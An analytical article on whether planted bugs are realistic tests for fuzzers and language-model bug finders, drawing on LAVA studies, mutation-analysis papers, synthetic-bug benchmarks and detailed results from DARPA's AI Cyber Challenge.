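Planted bugs can be realistic examples of what developers write and still be easier to find than the organic bugs left in a program, because earlier fuzzing has already removed the easy ones. Suppose developers create 100 bugs, of which a fuzzer can easily find 80. After a year of fuzzing and fixing, only the 20 hard bugs remain. If a tester then plants 100 new bugs with the same mix of easy and hard bugs, the fuzzer will find 80 of the planted bugs and none of the 20 remaining organic bugs.

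*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) shows that fuzzers find the easy bugs early. It covers about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions for 878 OSS-Fuzz projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of the projects, and the second in 20%. The share fell below 5% by the 26th session and then stayed at a median of about 2%. Sessions typically last about ten minutes by default, so many projects had bugs that a fuzzer could find almost immediately.

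The later figure of 2% also includes bugs that developers added during the fuzzing, so the decline for bugs that were there from the start must be even steeper. An organic bug in a project that nobody has fuzzed may be about as easy to find as one of LAVA's, but Bundt and colleagues' experiments can't settle this because they didn't include such a project.

They acknowledge that earlier security testing partly explains why the organic bugs are far from the main path, and add that such testing is now common for software where security matters. The bugs left after that testing are the relevant ones for judging how well a tool will find zero-days in such software, and LAVA's bugs are too easy to stand in for them. The experiment is much weaker evidence about neglected software.

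Bugs also survive for reasons other than distance. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes several cases in projects that OSS-Fuzz had tested for years:

- GStreamer, a system for playing audio and video, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities. The fuzzing covered only about 19% of its code.
- A critical vulnerability affecting the PDF viewer Evince was in DjVuLibre, a library for another document format that the fuzzing setup didn't include at all.
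- A bug in libxml2 requires an input larger than 2 gigabytes, while AFL normally limits inputs to 1 megabyte.
- A bug in Poppler requires the program to increase a counter about 4.3 billion times. The demonstration took 12 hours, but fuzzers usually stop a run after a fraction of a second.

A new test program might make some of GStreamer's bugs easy to find, because fuzzers had never run the relevant code, but the Poppler bug would remain hard for any ordinary fuzzer. How hard a bug is to find therefore depends on both the bug itself and how people have looked for it. A tool that just planted bugs further from the main path would reproduce only one of these sources of difficulty.

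### Harder triggers in easier places

Planted bugs can be harder to find than organic ones in some respects. *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (Geng, Li et al., 2020) examined the constants that an input must match to reach planted bugs and 80 real memory errors from the CVE register. In LAVA-M, 92% of the checks against these constants involve a four-byte integer, compared with 17% for the real vulnerabilities. About half of the checks in the real vulnerabilities involve a single character, which a fuzzer can guess in at most 256 attempts if it tries each value once.

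In one respect, however, LAVA-M's bugs are easier for fuzzers, because they use direct copies of input bytes, which are easier to control. For 62% of the real vulnerabilities, the program first transforms the input, for example by converting characters into numbers.

Geng and colleagues then changed the LAVA-M version of `base64` to match the real vulnerabilities more closely, and ran AFL on each version five times for five hours. With a realistic mixture of constants, AFL produced far more crashes than with the original. With added transformations, it found nothing, but it had found so little in the original that the difference could easily be due to chance. With both changes, AFL still produced significantly more crashes than with the original.

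Making the triggers more realistic made the planted bugs easier for plain AFL to find. The experiment covers only one small program and counts AFL's "unique" crashes, which can be a poor measure of the number of bugs. Still, it shows that planted bugs aren't always easier to find. LAVA's bugs are easy to reach but have unusually demanding triggers, and a dictionary or an equation solver removes most of the difficulty of triggering them. Plain AFL can therefore do worse on planted bugs than on organic ones, while QSYM does much better. Scores on planted bugs would then understate AFL's ability and overstate QSYM's, so a tester couldn't correct both by the same factor.

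### Improve planted bugs or abandon them?

Bundt and colleagues think it is simplistic to conclude that synthetic bugs are unsuitable for testing fuzzers. Planting is still the easiest way to produce many bugs with known triggers, and their experiments revealed useful differences between fuzzers, such as the advantage of using symbolic execution. They propose four improvements.

Researchers could make planted bugs more like organic ones in two ways. They could study the conditions that trigger organic bugs, which usually depend on calculations with several separate parts of the input, and have planting tools imitate them. They could also place bugs further from the code that fuzzers cover easily, while still making sure that an input can trigger them.

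Third, triggers should resist dictionaries and the splitting of comparisons into single bytes. Finally, Bundt and colleagues suggest using planted bugs as experiments on specific weaknesses. A tester could, for instance, plant a series of bugs behind increasingly complex text comparisons and see where tools like QSYM begin to fail. This would be useful even if the bugs were unlike organic ones, because the test measures one ability and isn't meant to predict a detection rate.

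Geng and colleagues make similar proposals and add that planted bugs should trigger only when the program is in a particular state, as many real bugs do. For example, a line that uses a piece of memory might be safe unless an earlier step has released it, so reaching that line isn't enough to trigger the bug.

Many fuzzing researchers have moved away from automatic planting. Schloegel and colleagues say it often produces shallow bugs that suit fuzzers, and that experts generally no longer recommend it for evaluations. One alternative is mutation analysis, which makes many copies of a program, each with one small change made by a rule, and checks which changes a tool detects. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that these changes produce a wider range of bugs than LAVA does, but says some may be impossible to trigger.

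Replacing LAVA with a better fixed collection of bugs would not stop developers from overfitting their tools to it. *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) makes this criticism of LAVA, Magma and FixReverter. It gives researchers guidelines for building their own test sets for the programming language Rust, so that developers have no single benchmark to tune their tools to.

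## Are planted bugs more alike than organic ones, and easier for language models?

Fuzzers can exploit the regular triggers of LAVA's bugs. A language model reads the source code, so it could exploit other regularities, such as the kind of mistake or the style of the surrounding code. Planted bugs might fall into fewer types than organic ones, carry signs of planting, or be easier for a model to find, and each of these can be true without the others. For example, a hundred planted off-by-one errors are all one type, but they could still look like a programmer's own mistakes and be very hard to find.

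Most of the evidence concerns ordinary bugs, which make a program produce wrong results, rather than vulnerabilities.

### Do planted bugs fall into fewer types?

*A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that planted vulnerabilities may be less complex and varied than real ones. There is good evidence of this for bugs made by simple rules. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) compares the default rules of two mutation tools, PiTest and mutmut, with a list of 23 common kinds of programming mistake. The rules swap operators, shift boundaries and reverse conditions, and together they produce only 10 of the 23 kinds. For instance, none makes a program call a function that a newer version of a library has removed.

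Language models can make more varied bugs, depending on what people ask them to do. In *BugPilot*, researchers from Microsoft and three universities had an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 produce bugs in real Python programs. Sometimes they told the agent to introduce a bug. At other times they told it to add a new feature without breaking anything, and kept the result as a bug whenever an existing test failed. These accidental bugs are neither planted nor organic in the usual sense, because the agent didn't intend them and no developer made them.

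A language model then sorted these bugs, and those in several existing collections, into ten types. Bugs from SWE-smith, the earlier planting system, were mostly errors in logic and conditions. Most of the agent's deliberate bugs either failed to keep stored information up to date or made parts of a program share data that they should copy. The accidental bugs were spread more evenly across the types, much like the human-made bugs in two other collections, SWE-bench and R2E-Gym.

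The prompts explain some of this difference. The prompt for deliberate bugs suggested five kinds, all involving shared data or data that changes unexpectedly, and the agent mostly produced those. CyberForge's vulnerabilities also cluster in a few categories, and in one of its pipelines, the model was instructed to weaken an existing check. The clustering may therefore come more from narrow instructions than from planting itself. If so, testers could reduce it by asking for a wider range of bugs.

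The accidental bugs also came with much larger edits, which changed 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 for SWE-smith's bugs and 1.3 for the deliberate ones. But the prompt specified a complex feature with changes in at least two files. The edit also contains the whole feature, of which the bug may be a small part, and about half of the added lines are documentation. Larger edits aren't necessarily more realistic either. Human-made bugs average 1.2 files in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that engineers have checked, and 2.6 in R2E-Gym.

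Some of the accidental bugs are hardly bugs. In one example, the agent added a module to Faker, a library that generates fake data, and a test failed because the new module wasn't on the test's list of expected modules. Another test failed because the agent had improved the colour contrast of some text. Most programmers would update these tests.

### Planted bugs aren't always easier to repair

BugPilot also measured how often three models could repair each kind of bug. The models received the program and a description of the problem, and succeeded if the relevant tests then passed.

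| Bugs | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made, SWE-bench Verified | 70.8% | 65.7% | 29.3% |
| Human-made, R2E-Gym | 63.5% | 68.7% | 32.8% |
| SWE-smith | 65.9% | 77.5% | 29.4% |
| Agent, deliberate | 54.6% | 67.8% | 13.4% |
| Agent, accidental | 41.4% | 53.4% | 18.5% |

The 70.8% figure comes from a run with different supporting software. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 66.9% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified when it ran with the software that the team used for the other figures.

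Synthetic bugs weren't consistently easier for the models to repair. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired fewer of the agent's bugs, deliberate or accidental, than of either human-made set. SWE-smith's bugs were easier than the human-made ones for GPT-5, but not clearly easier for the other two models. The accidental bugs weren't always the hardest, as GPT-4o repaired more of them than of the deliberate ones.

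The researchers prompted for bugs that nobody could reliably detect by reading the code and that would require a debugger, which is probably why the deliberate bugs were hard. Rule-made bugs are much easier. In a pilot for *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, leading models repaired at least 90% of bugs in the style of simple mutation rules.

Two more comparisons found planted bugs harder. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes models that learned to create bugs by reversing real fixes, and every model tested repaired fewer of these bugs than of those in SWE-bench Verified. *DataTrace* (2026) tests whether models can identify the causes of faults in data pipelines, the programs that move and transform data. GPT-5 identified 43% of the planted causes and 70% of the organic ones, while GPT-5-mini identified 19% and 45%. But the organic sample contained only ten incidents, which each model attempted twice.

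The human-made collections also have the usual weaknesses of lists of known bugs, so a planted bug could be harder to find than the bugs in these collections and still be easier to find than the bugs everyone has missed.

More importantly, repair is a different task from discovery. In a repair task, the model is given a known bug and its symptoms, whereas in zero-day discovery it has to find the faulty code among thousands of correct functions. Signs that a bug was planted would help much more with this search than with repair. The repair rates therefore can't rule out that planted bugs are easier to discover.

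### Can people and models recognise planted bugs?

Some planted bugs are obvious. *BuggyMLE* (2026) rates the realism of bugs that its researchers planted in machine-learning code. The scale runs from open sabotage, with invented comments to justify it, up to errors an honest programmer might make, such as choosing an unsuitable mathematical function for the layers of a neural network. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), which presents a benchmark of planted vulnerabilities, warns that the style of the code may change suddenly at the planted bug, which is a subtler sign.

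In *SWE-Synth*, Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could tell synthetic bugs from real ones. They made the synthetic bugs by deleting the body of a function or class, having a language model rewrite it, and keeping the new version if it failed at least one test. Eleven people with Python experience then labelled bugs as real or synthetic, giving 377 answers in total.

| | Labelled "real" | Labelled "synthetic" | Correct |
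|---|---|---|---|
| Real bugs | 125 | 68 | 64.8% |
| Synthetic bugs | 101 | 83 | 45.1% |
| All bugs | 226 | 151 | 55.2% |

Pham and colleagues conclude that participants recognised real bugs reasonably well but found synthetic ones hard to identify. However, participants answered "real" 60% of the time, which raises their accuracy on real bugs and lowers it on synthetic ones. A better measure is the gap between how often they answered "real" for real bugs (65%) and for synthetic ones (55%). If all the answers were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The participants could therefore distinguish the two kinds only slightly, if at all.

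Unlike a bug finder, the participants had the fix, the error log and a short description of the bug written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But they saw only a snippet of code rather than the whole program, so they had little chance to notice that its style differed from the rest.

In a similar study in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, expert programmers were right 55% of the time. This result is less informative because the "natural" bugs came from a collection that the paper describes as synthetic.

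Human judgement can't rule out that a model would find signs of planting that people miss. A model is trained on far more code than any person has read, so it may detect that a function resembles the work of a particular language model or differs from a published version it has memorized. Developers could also train a model on thousands of correctly labelled planted bugs, whereas each participant in the SWE-Synth study judged about 34.

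Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WitnessGym*, tested whether language models can tell planted bugs from historical ones. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 plant bugs in six Java projects, then paired 700 of these with 700 historical bugs from the same projects, matching edits of similar size. GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw both edits in each pair and chose the more realistic one. They picked the historical bug 51.6% and 52.1% of the time, hardly better than guessing. When the researchers added conspicuous marks to 100 of the planted bugs, the models were right in 92% and 84.5% of their judgements, so they could recognise signs that were obvious enough.

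This is better evidence than a human study, but it covers only the edits, since the models didn't see the whole program. The edits were matched for size, so size gave no clue, and the models weren't trained for the task.

### Comparing the program with its original

A planted bug can look entirely natural and still be easy to find if the original program is public, because the bug is wherever the two versions differ. In *AttackonCTF*, Rostami, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in HackTheSilicon, a contest to find vulnerabilities planted in computer chip designs. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 50 vulnerabilities from three contests in 2025. All 50 were in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip from Google.

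In one setup, they showed a model only the differences between the original and altered designs. In the others, they gave it the altered design and a search system that retrieved similar code from the original project, sometimes along with the project's history or descriptions of common weaknesses. The models found 75% to 83% of the vulnerabilities.

Rostami and colleagues then rewrote parts of the altered designs by renaming items, rearranging the logic and adding harmless differences. They used a formal verification tool to check that the rewritten designs were equivalent. The vulnerabilities remained, but a comparison with the original now turned up many irrelevant changes. The rewriting reduced the models' accuracy by 50% at a low setting and by 78.6% at the highest.

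They conclude that the models had relied on comparison rather than reasoning about security. The rewriting may also have made the code harder to understand, which could explain part of the drop. Still, most benchmarks of planted bugs use well-known open-source programs, so any model that can download the original or has memorised it can make the same comparison.

### Real bugs and mutants in the same designs

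Comparisons of how well models find planted and real bugs often use different programs for each. According to *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities* (2025), for example, GPT-4o did better on Juliet, a suite of artificial test programs, than on CVEfixes, a collection of real vulnerable code. Real code is also longer and messier, so this doesn't show that the planted bugs themselves were easier to find.

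*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) avoided this problem by using the same hardware designs for both kinds of bug. Each design is a small module in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, with a specification of what it should do. For 42 designs, the benchmark has a correct version, a version with a "real" bug, and a mutant, made by applying one small rule-based change to the correct version, such as swapping an operator. Twelve models each saw one version at a time with its specification and had to judge whether it was correct without running it.

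| Version of the design | Judgements | Wrong judgements |
|---|---|---|
| "Real" bug | 504 | 28 (5.6%) |
| Mutant | 504 | 9 (1.8%) |

The models missed "real" bugs about three times as often as mutants. Ten of the twelve models showed a difference in this direction, and a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. A tester who measured the miss rate on mutants would therefore seriously underestimate the miss rate on "real" bugs. The detection rates look much closer, at 98.2% for mutants and 94.4% for "real" bugs, because these bugs were easy for most models.

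The "real" bugs in this comparison were mistakes that versions of the language model Qwen2.5-Coder made when trying to write each module from its specification. The result shows that these accidental bugs are harder to spot than mutants. Mahmud suggests this is because the code around them was also generated to look right, while a mutant has one visibly wrong symbol. The comparison didn't include bugs written by human developers, which may differ from both.

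Memorization may also have contributed, since Mahmud notes that the correct versions may be in the models' training data. A mutant differs from the correct version by one change, so a model that has memorized the original could detect that change, much as the models did in HackTheSilicon. Memorization would help less with a module that another model wrote from scratch.

A model can also get a low miss rate by calling almost every module buggy. On the full set of 114 designs, GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the bugs but rejected 59% of the correct modules. The models rejected the correct versions about equally often in both tests (21% and 22%), so over-rejection doesn't explain the gap between mutants and "real" bugs. But it probably makes the gap smaller, because a model that rejects nearly everything catches both kinds.

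Mahmud also removed six supposed bugs from the original 120 designs because these modules had failed their tests due to simulator quirks, not faulty logic. The six accounted for half of the bugs that the models had apparently missed. Without this check, the models would have lost points for correct answers, and the "real" bugs would have looked harder than they were.

The mutants in this study are about the simplest planted bugs possible, and other planted bugs can be much harder. Qi and colleagues gave models the location and type of a planted bug and asked them to write a test that exposes it. When the bug was a reversed or weakened condition, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80% of cases where the program ran at most 40 functions before exposing the bug, but in only 52% where it ran more than 120. Rewriting the code around the bug also made the task harder. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80% of cases with one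 such change and in 59% with ten.

### Looking like a real bug and behaving like one

CyberForge's developers judged realism by comparing the size of planted edits with that of real fixes. Such comparisons cover a bug's text but not its effect on how the program behaves. In *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing*, Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023) measured both syntactic similarity, which is how closely the text of the planted bug matches that of the real one, and semantic similarity, which is how closely the behaviour of the two faulty programs matches.

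The code below simplifies their example. It removes an item from a collection and returns its value, or `null` if there was no such item.

```java
/* correct */
Item found = items.remove(key);
return (found != null) ? found.get() : null;

/* the real bug */
return items.remove(key).get();

/* a mutant */
Item found = items.remove(key);
return (true) ? found.get() : null;
```

The mutant and the real bug in the original example both try to get a value even when there is no item, so they fail on exactly the same inputs. But their syntactic similarity is only 0.48 on a standard scale from 0 to 1.

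To compare behaviour, Ojdanic and colleagues ran the same tests on both faulty programs and used this formula:

similarity = (tests that fail on both) / √(tests that fail on the real bug × tests that fail on the planted bug)

Suppose the real bug makes tests 1 and 2 fail, and the planted bug makes tests 2 and 3 fail. The bugs share one failing test, so their similarity is 1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.5. If both bugs make exactly the same tests fail, the similarity is 1, and the researchers say the planted bug resembles the real one.

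They used four planting tools on programs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, and found that similarity in code didn't reflect similarity in behavior. One tool, iBiR, reverses common bug-fix patterns. Another, DeepMutation, was trained on about 787,000 real fixes to write bugs that look real.

| Tool | Method | Real bugs that at least one planted bug resembled |
|---|---|---|
| iBiR | Reversed fix patterns | 76.4% |
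| PiTest | Simple rules | 65.1% |
| µBERT | A language model trained on code | 61.4% |
| DeepMutation | Learning from real fixes | 9.8% |

DeepMutation had the lowest score even though its developers designed it to imitate real bugs. It produced far fewer planted bugs than the others, which gave it fewer chances to match a real one. But its bugs were also easier to catch, each causing about ten more tests to fail on average.

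A tool can score high in this table even if most of its planted bugs don't behave like real ones, because a tool that makes thousands of changes near a real bug is likely to match its behaviour once by luck. *iBiR* (2023), which introduced the tool of that name, gives a better idea of what happens when a tool plants a limited number of bugs. The tool finds the parts of a program that share words with the report of a real bug, then plants bugs there by reversing common fixes, for example by removing a condition.

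The researchers planted 100 bugs for each of 280 real ones. They counted a planted bug as coupled to the real bug if every test that detected the planted bug also detected the real one. iBiR produced at least one coupled bug for about 36% of the real bugs, compared with under 4% for ordinary mutation, which made changes at random places. The median semantic similarity was 0.577 for iBiR and 0.134 for mutation.

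Much of iBiR's advantage may come from choosing the right place to plant a bug, since ordinary mutation changes code throughout the program. Location also seemed to matter in Bundt and colleagues' experiments with fuzzers.

Both kinds of similarity matter for a language model. A model that runs tests will detect the mutant in the Java example exactly when it would detect the real bug. A model that only reads the code could find the mutant more easily, because programmers rarely write a condition that is always true. Conversely, an edit that looks like a programmer's mistake may fail so many tests that any model with access to them finds it at once. Testers therefore need to check both the text and the behaviour of a planted bug to establish that it is as hard to find as a real one. iBiR needs a report of a real bug to imitate, so its results don't show whether planted bugs behave like unreported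 real bugs.

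## What happened when planted and unknown bugs sat in the same programs?

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025, is the largest test in which autonomous systems faced planted and unknown bugs at the same time. The organisers planted vulnerabilities in real open-source programs and gave points for any vulnerability a system could demonstrate, planted or not. The systems found both kinds, whereas Bundt and colleagues' fuzzers had found 155 planted bugs and no organic ones in programs that held both.

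Forty-two teams entered DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and seven reached the final. Each team built a "cyber reasoning system" that runs without human help and combines language models with conventional tools such as fuzzers. The fullest account is *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* by Cen Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who had the competition's database and the finalists' code. The group includes Taesoo Kim, who led the winning team, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped run the competition.

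### Real projects with new bugs

In the final, held in summer 2025, the systems ran for about 143 hours, and the teams could not intervene. Each system could use $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model services. The organisers set 53 tasks, but five had no harness and didn't count towards the score. The other 48 came from 24 projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java, including the download tool curl, the network analyser Wireshark and the PDF library PDFBox.

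Sixteen of the tasks were full scans, in which a system received a whole program and had 12 hours to search it. The other 32 were delta scans, in which it received a program and a proposed change to the code, and had six hours to find vulnerabilities that the change introduced or exposed. In an example from DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the change exposes a vulnerability by switching on faulty code that was already in the program.

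To get credit for a discovery, a system had to submit a PoV that reliably crashed the program through one of its harnesses. The same rule applied to planted and unknown bugs, which makes the two counts easier to compare, but it excluded real vulnerabilities that no harness reaches or that cause no crash.

The scored tasks contained 63 planted bugs, 40 in C and 23 in Java, of 34 CWE types. They ranged from memory errors to path traversal, in which an attacker makes a program open files outside the permitted folder. People wrote most of them by hand, drawing on old vulnerabilities without copying them, so that the bugs couldn't be in a language model's training data. In DARPA's podcast *AIxCC* (2025), programme manager Andrew Carney says that no person or language model had seen them before.

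Cen Zhang and colleagues report that a few of the 63 were genuine zero-days, which the organisers had come across while preparing the tasks or found in unpublished OSS-Fuzz results. The official score for "synthetic" vulnerabilities therefore includes some that were not planted.

Other tasks had no planted bugs and were used only to look for unknown ones. Cen Zhang and colleagues report eight such tasks, although their list of projects implies at least ten.

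### Why the published totals differ

DARPA (2024) reported that nearly 40 systems in the August 2024 semifinal searched altered versions of five projects: the Linux kernel, the automation server Jenkins, the web server Nginx, SQLite and the text-extraction tool Apache Tika. Besides the planted bugs, the systems found one real bug, in SQLite.

| Round | Planted bugs | Found | Patched | Real bugs announced |
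|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semifinal | 59 | 22 (37%) | 15 (25%) | 1 |
| Final, as first announced | 70 | 54 (77%) | 43 (61%) | 18 |
| Final, as corrected | 63 | 54 (86%) | 43 (68%) | 18 |

The rise from 37% to 86% doesn't simply measure progress, because the organisers used different projects and different planted bugs in the two rounds.

The figure of 70 comes from the award ceremony, where Carney presented the results (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* repeated the percentages based on it, and DARPA's podcast still gave 70 in September. An editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) corrects the figure to 63 "upon further review", without explaining why.

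The rules suggest that the total could change after the event because the organisers did not fix a list of vulnerabilities in advance. They counted them after the round by grouping all the PoVs, their own and the teams', by underlying fault. The other seven bugs may also have been in the five unscored tasks. The corrected article also contains a smaller error. It says the systems patched 68% of the bugs they found, but the 43 patched bugs are 68% of all 63 planted bugs and 80% of the 54 that the systems found.

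The count of real vulnerabilities grew as people examined the results. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025 and noted in its slides that more information would follow when disclosure was complete. Cen Zhang and colleagues count 25 distinct vulnerabilities in ten projects, including 12 that the systems patched.

*Hack to the Future*, Woeste's account of how the findings reached the projects' maintainers, gives the highest figure, 27 issues reproduced by engineers from the security firm Ada Logics. Not all of these were zero-days. OSS-Fuzz had already found one, maintainers had fixed others before the engineers tested them, and some didn't count as security problems under the project's own rules. For example, the maintainers of Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files, warn users to expect any kind of exception (Java's way of reporting an error) when they process a document. They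 therefore don't consider an input that merely causes an exception to be a vulnerability, even though it could earn points in the competition.

With planted bugs, the organisers decide what counts as a vulnerability, so a system isn't penalised if it can't tell one from a harmless crash. In a real hunt, that system wastes maintainers' time by reporting harmless crashes.

### More than half the planted bugs needed no AI

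Cen Zhang and colleagues tested how many of the planted bugs an ordinary parallel fuzzer could find. They gave it 16 processor cores per harness and up to six hours, ran it three times, and counted a bug as found if any run triggered it. The table combines the fuzzer's results with those of the seven competing systems.

| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by the fuzzer | 30 (75%) | 4 (17%) | 34 (54%) |
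| Found only by the competing systems | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The competing systems found 54 bugs in all, so they must have found 32 of the fuzzer's 34. A fuzzer alone could therefore have found 59% of the bugs they found. The fuzzer had an advantage, though, because the researchers ran it only on harnesses that led to planted bugs. The competing systems had to divide their computing power among as many as 55 harnesses per project, most of which did not lead to a planted bug.

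The Java bugs were harder for the fuzzer for several reasons. The inputs follow stricter formats, such as XML, and the seed inputs were poorer. Many of the Java bugs also make a program run endlessly or use up its memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

Many of the C bugs were easy on purpose. According to the organisers' documents, the tasks based on Wireshark, the system manager systemd and the network proxy shadowsocks were meant to test patching and deduplication (recognising which crashes have the same cause). A fuzzer could find most of the bugs in them. These three projects contained 21 of the 40 planted C bugs, and a third of all planted bugs. The 86% score therefore includes bugs that the organisers did not intend as a test of discovery.

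### What the language models added

Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 of the 22 bugs that the fuzzer missed. Cen Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these finds to language models. They can't prove this for individual bugs, because the systems mixed many techniques and kept incomplete logs. Their best evidence is FuzzingBrain, a system that used only parallel fuzzing and language models and found several bugs that fuzzing alone did not.

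Delta-scan tasks contained 15 of the 22 bugs, but fewer than half of all the planted bugs. In these tasks, the code change showed the system where to look. The changes that contained planted bugs were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, short enough for a model to read in full and then work out an input for each suspicious line. The delta-scan results are therefore more relevant to checking new changes before accepting them than to searching an established program for zero-days, where there is usually no such pointer.

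The models overcame three main kinds of obstacle:

- Some inputs had to follow a complicated format, such as a PDF file with an embedded form or a valid Excel spreadsheet. Random changes to such a file mostly produce something that the program rejects at once.
- Some programs transformed or filtered the input before it reached the bug, for instance by decompressing it, decoding web addresses or comparing it with a text pattern.
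- In some programs, the path to the bug went through a function pointer, a variable that determines which function runs next. Searching the source code for the function's name doesn't reveal such a call.

A model can do better here than a fuzzer when, for example, the input is a compressed file. If a fuzzer changes one byte, the file usually no longer decompresses, so the change never reaches the faulty code. The competing systems mostly asked the model for a short Python program that would produce the input. Such a program can build the harmful content first and then compress it, which keeps the file valid.

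All seven systems missed the same nine planted bugs, and the fuzzer found only two of them. Two of the remaining seven bugs are in curl, behind layers of encryption and encoding. One requires data encrypted with the standard cipher AES and then converted to text. The models kept making up the results of these calculations instead of running a tool to do them.

Four of the nine are in PDFBox. The organisers had put six bugs behind one of its harnesses, four that make the program hang and two that exhaust its memory. Inputs kept triggering the easiest one, which stopped the program before it could reach the others. The hangs also looked so alike that a system could hardly tell whether it had found one bug or several. A system could have repaired the first bug in its own copy of the program and kept searching, but none tried.

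### Signs that someone had planted the bugs

At least three of the planted bugs were backdoors labelled with the word "flag". In capture-the-flag contests, a flag is secret text that players obtain to prove they have broken into a program. Real developers have little reason to use the word this way, so a language model trained on text about such contests could recognise the code as a puzzle. The three backdoors were in curl, systemd and the Java library Commons Compress, and a system could repair each bug by deleting the backdoor.

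The five planted bugs in shadowsocks were memory overflows in one large function that reads configuration files, and they differed only in their line numbers. Because they repeat the same mistake, they don't count as five separate tests of a bug finder. Three systems patched some of these overflows without a PoV. Cen Zhang and colleagues explain that systems which recognised the pattern could fix every instance together.

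In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes the bugs that the organisers planted in his program. Three were nearly identical. Each was in support for a network protocol that the organisers had made up, and each crashed curl by making it use a pointer to address zero. The other three were more varied. In one, curl copies a line of a web server's reply into a 64-byte buffer without checking whether the line fits.

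Stenberg calls the first of the invented-protocol bugs "rather crude". He considers all six straightforward and suspects many current tools would find them, though he notes the bugs in other projects may have been harder. He heard that the organisers had planned to put back flaws from old CVEs, and doesn't know why they didn't in curl.

His verdict is about how the bugs look to someone reading the code. Judging by how the bugs are spread over the tasks, at least one of the three flaws in made-up protocols was probably among the two curl bugs that no system could trigger. A bug can be obvious in the source code and still be very hard to demonstrate, because the attacker has to get an input through all the code that runs before it. AIxCC required a PoV for every discovery, so it measured the ability to spot a bug and the ability to trigger it together.

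A system could also have picked out the code changes with planted bugs by counting lines. The longest of them had 1,407 lines, while the changes with nothing planted in them ranged from 3,200 lines to more than a million. There is no evidence that any system did this, but a tester who wants to know whether a model raises false alarms on harmless changes would first have to make them similar in size to the changes with planted bugs.

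### Misses caused by crashes and wrong settings

A system that missed a planted bug in AIxCC may still have been able to find it. The organisers released the tasks in seven phases, and some systems stopped working long before the last one. Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third phase and Theori's showed none after the fourth, yet they finished second and third. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 PoVs for a single bug before it ran out of resources and crashed. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than the runner-up, and gained most of its lead after its closest rivals had stopped. But even Team Atlanta's system was unavailable for all the tasks based on POI, which contained 7 of the 23 planted Java bugs.

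Smaller problems cost the systems individual bugs that the fuzzer could find:

- Building Wireshark produces 47 harnesses of 455 megabytes each, which filled some systems' disks or memory.
- A bug in the video decoder dav1d shows itself only with a sanitizer that checks for integer overflow. Trail of Bits' system was the only one to handle this correctly.
- One systemd bug crashes the program only on the second run of the same input. The organisers ran each PoV 100 times, but some systems tried it once and threw it away.
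- Some systems grouped crashes by function and so treated the five shadowsocks overflows as a single bug.

In the last two cases, a system had an input that triggered the bug but got no credit. These errors matter for a tool meant to work unattended, but they provide little evidence about whether a language model can recognise a vulnerability. Cen Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

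The scoring rules also affected the ranking. A PoV was worth at most 2 points and a patch at most 6, and both lost up to half their value as the deadline approached. The organisers then multiplied each task's score by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of a system's submissions that were correct. A system with half its submissions wrong lost about 6% of its points. Theori lost 16.3 points this way because it submitted many faulty patches. Without that loss it would have finished second, ahead of Trail of Bits, which beat it by 8.7 points. Final scores are therefore a poor way to decide which system is best at finding bugs.

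### Planted and real finds by language

| | C | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 40 | 23 |
| Planted bugs found | 36–38 | 16–18 |
| Real bugs found, as announced in August 2025 | 6 | 12 |
| Real bugs patched, as announced in August 2025 | 0 | 11 |

The ranges are calculated from the other totals and allow for uncertainty about the two bugs that the fuzzer found but no system did. The planted bugs were a poor guide to where the systems would find real ones, because about two-thirds of the planted bugs they found were in C, while two-thirds of the real ones they found were in Java.

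Earlier testing may explain much of the reversal. OSS-Fuzz had already exposed the easy bugs in well-known C programs, as it had in `file`, which Bundt and colleagues used in their experiments. But it did not cover some of the AIxCC projects until the organisers had them added. There was also more left to find in the Java projects. Five of the seven full-scan tasks with nothing planted in them were in Java, and Woeste lists two of those five projects as having real bugs.

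Without further assumptions, we can't calculate a detection rate for real bugs to compare with the 86% for planted ones. We can compare how often the systems repaired the bugs they found. They patched 43 of the 54 planted bugs (80%), but only 11 of the 18 real ones (61%), or 12 of 25 (48%) by the later count. Some planted bugs were unusually easy to repair, like the backdoors that only needed deleting. However, the samples of real bugs are small, and for three of the 11 patches the system had no PoV to demonstrate the flaw.

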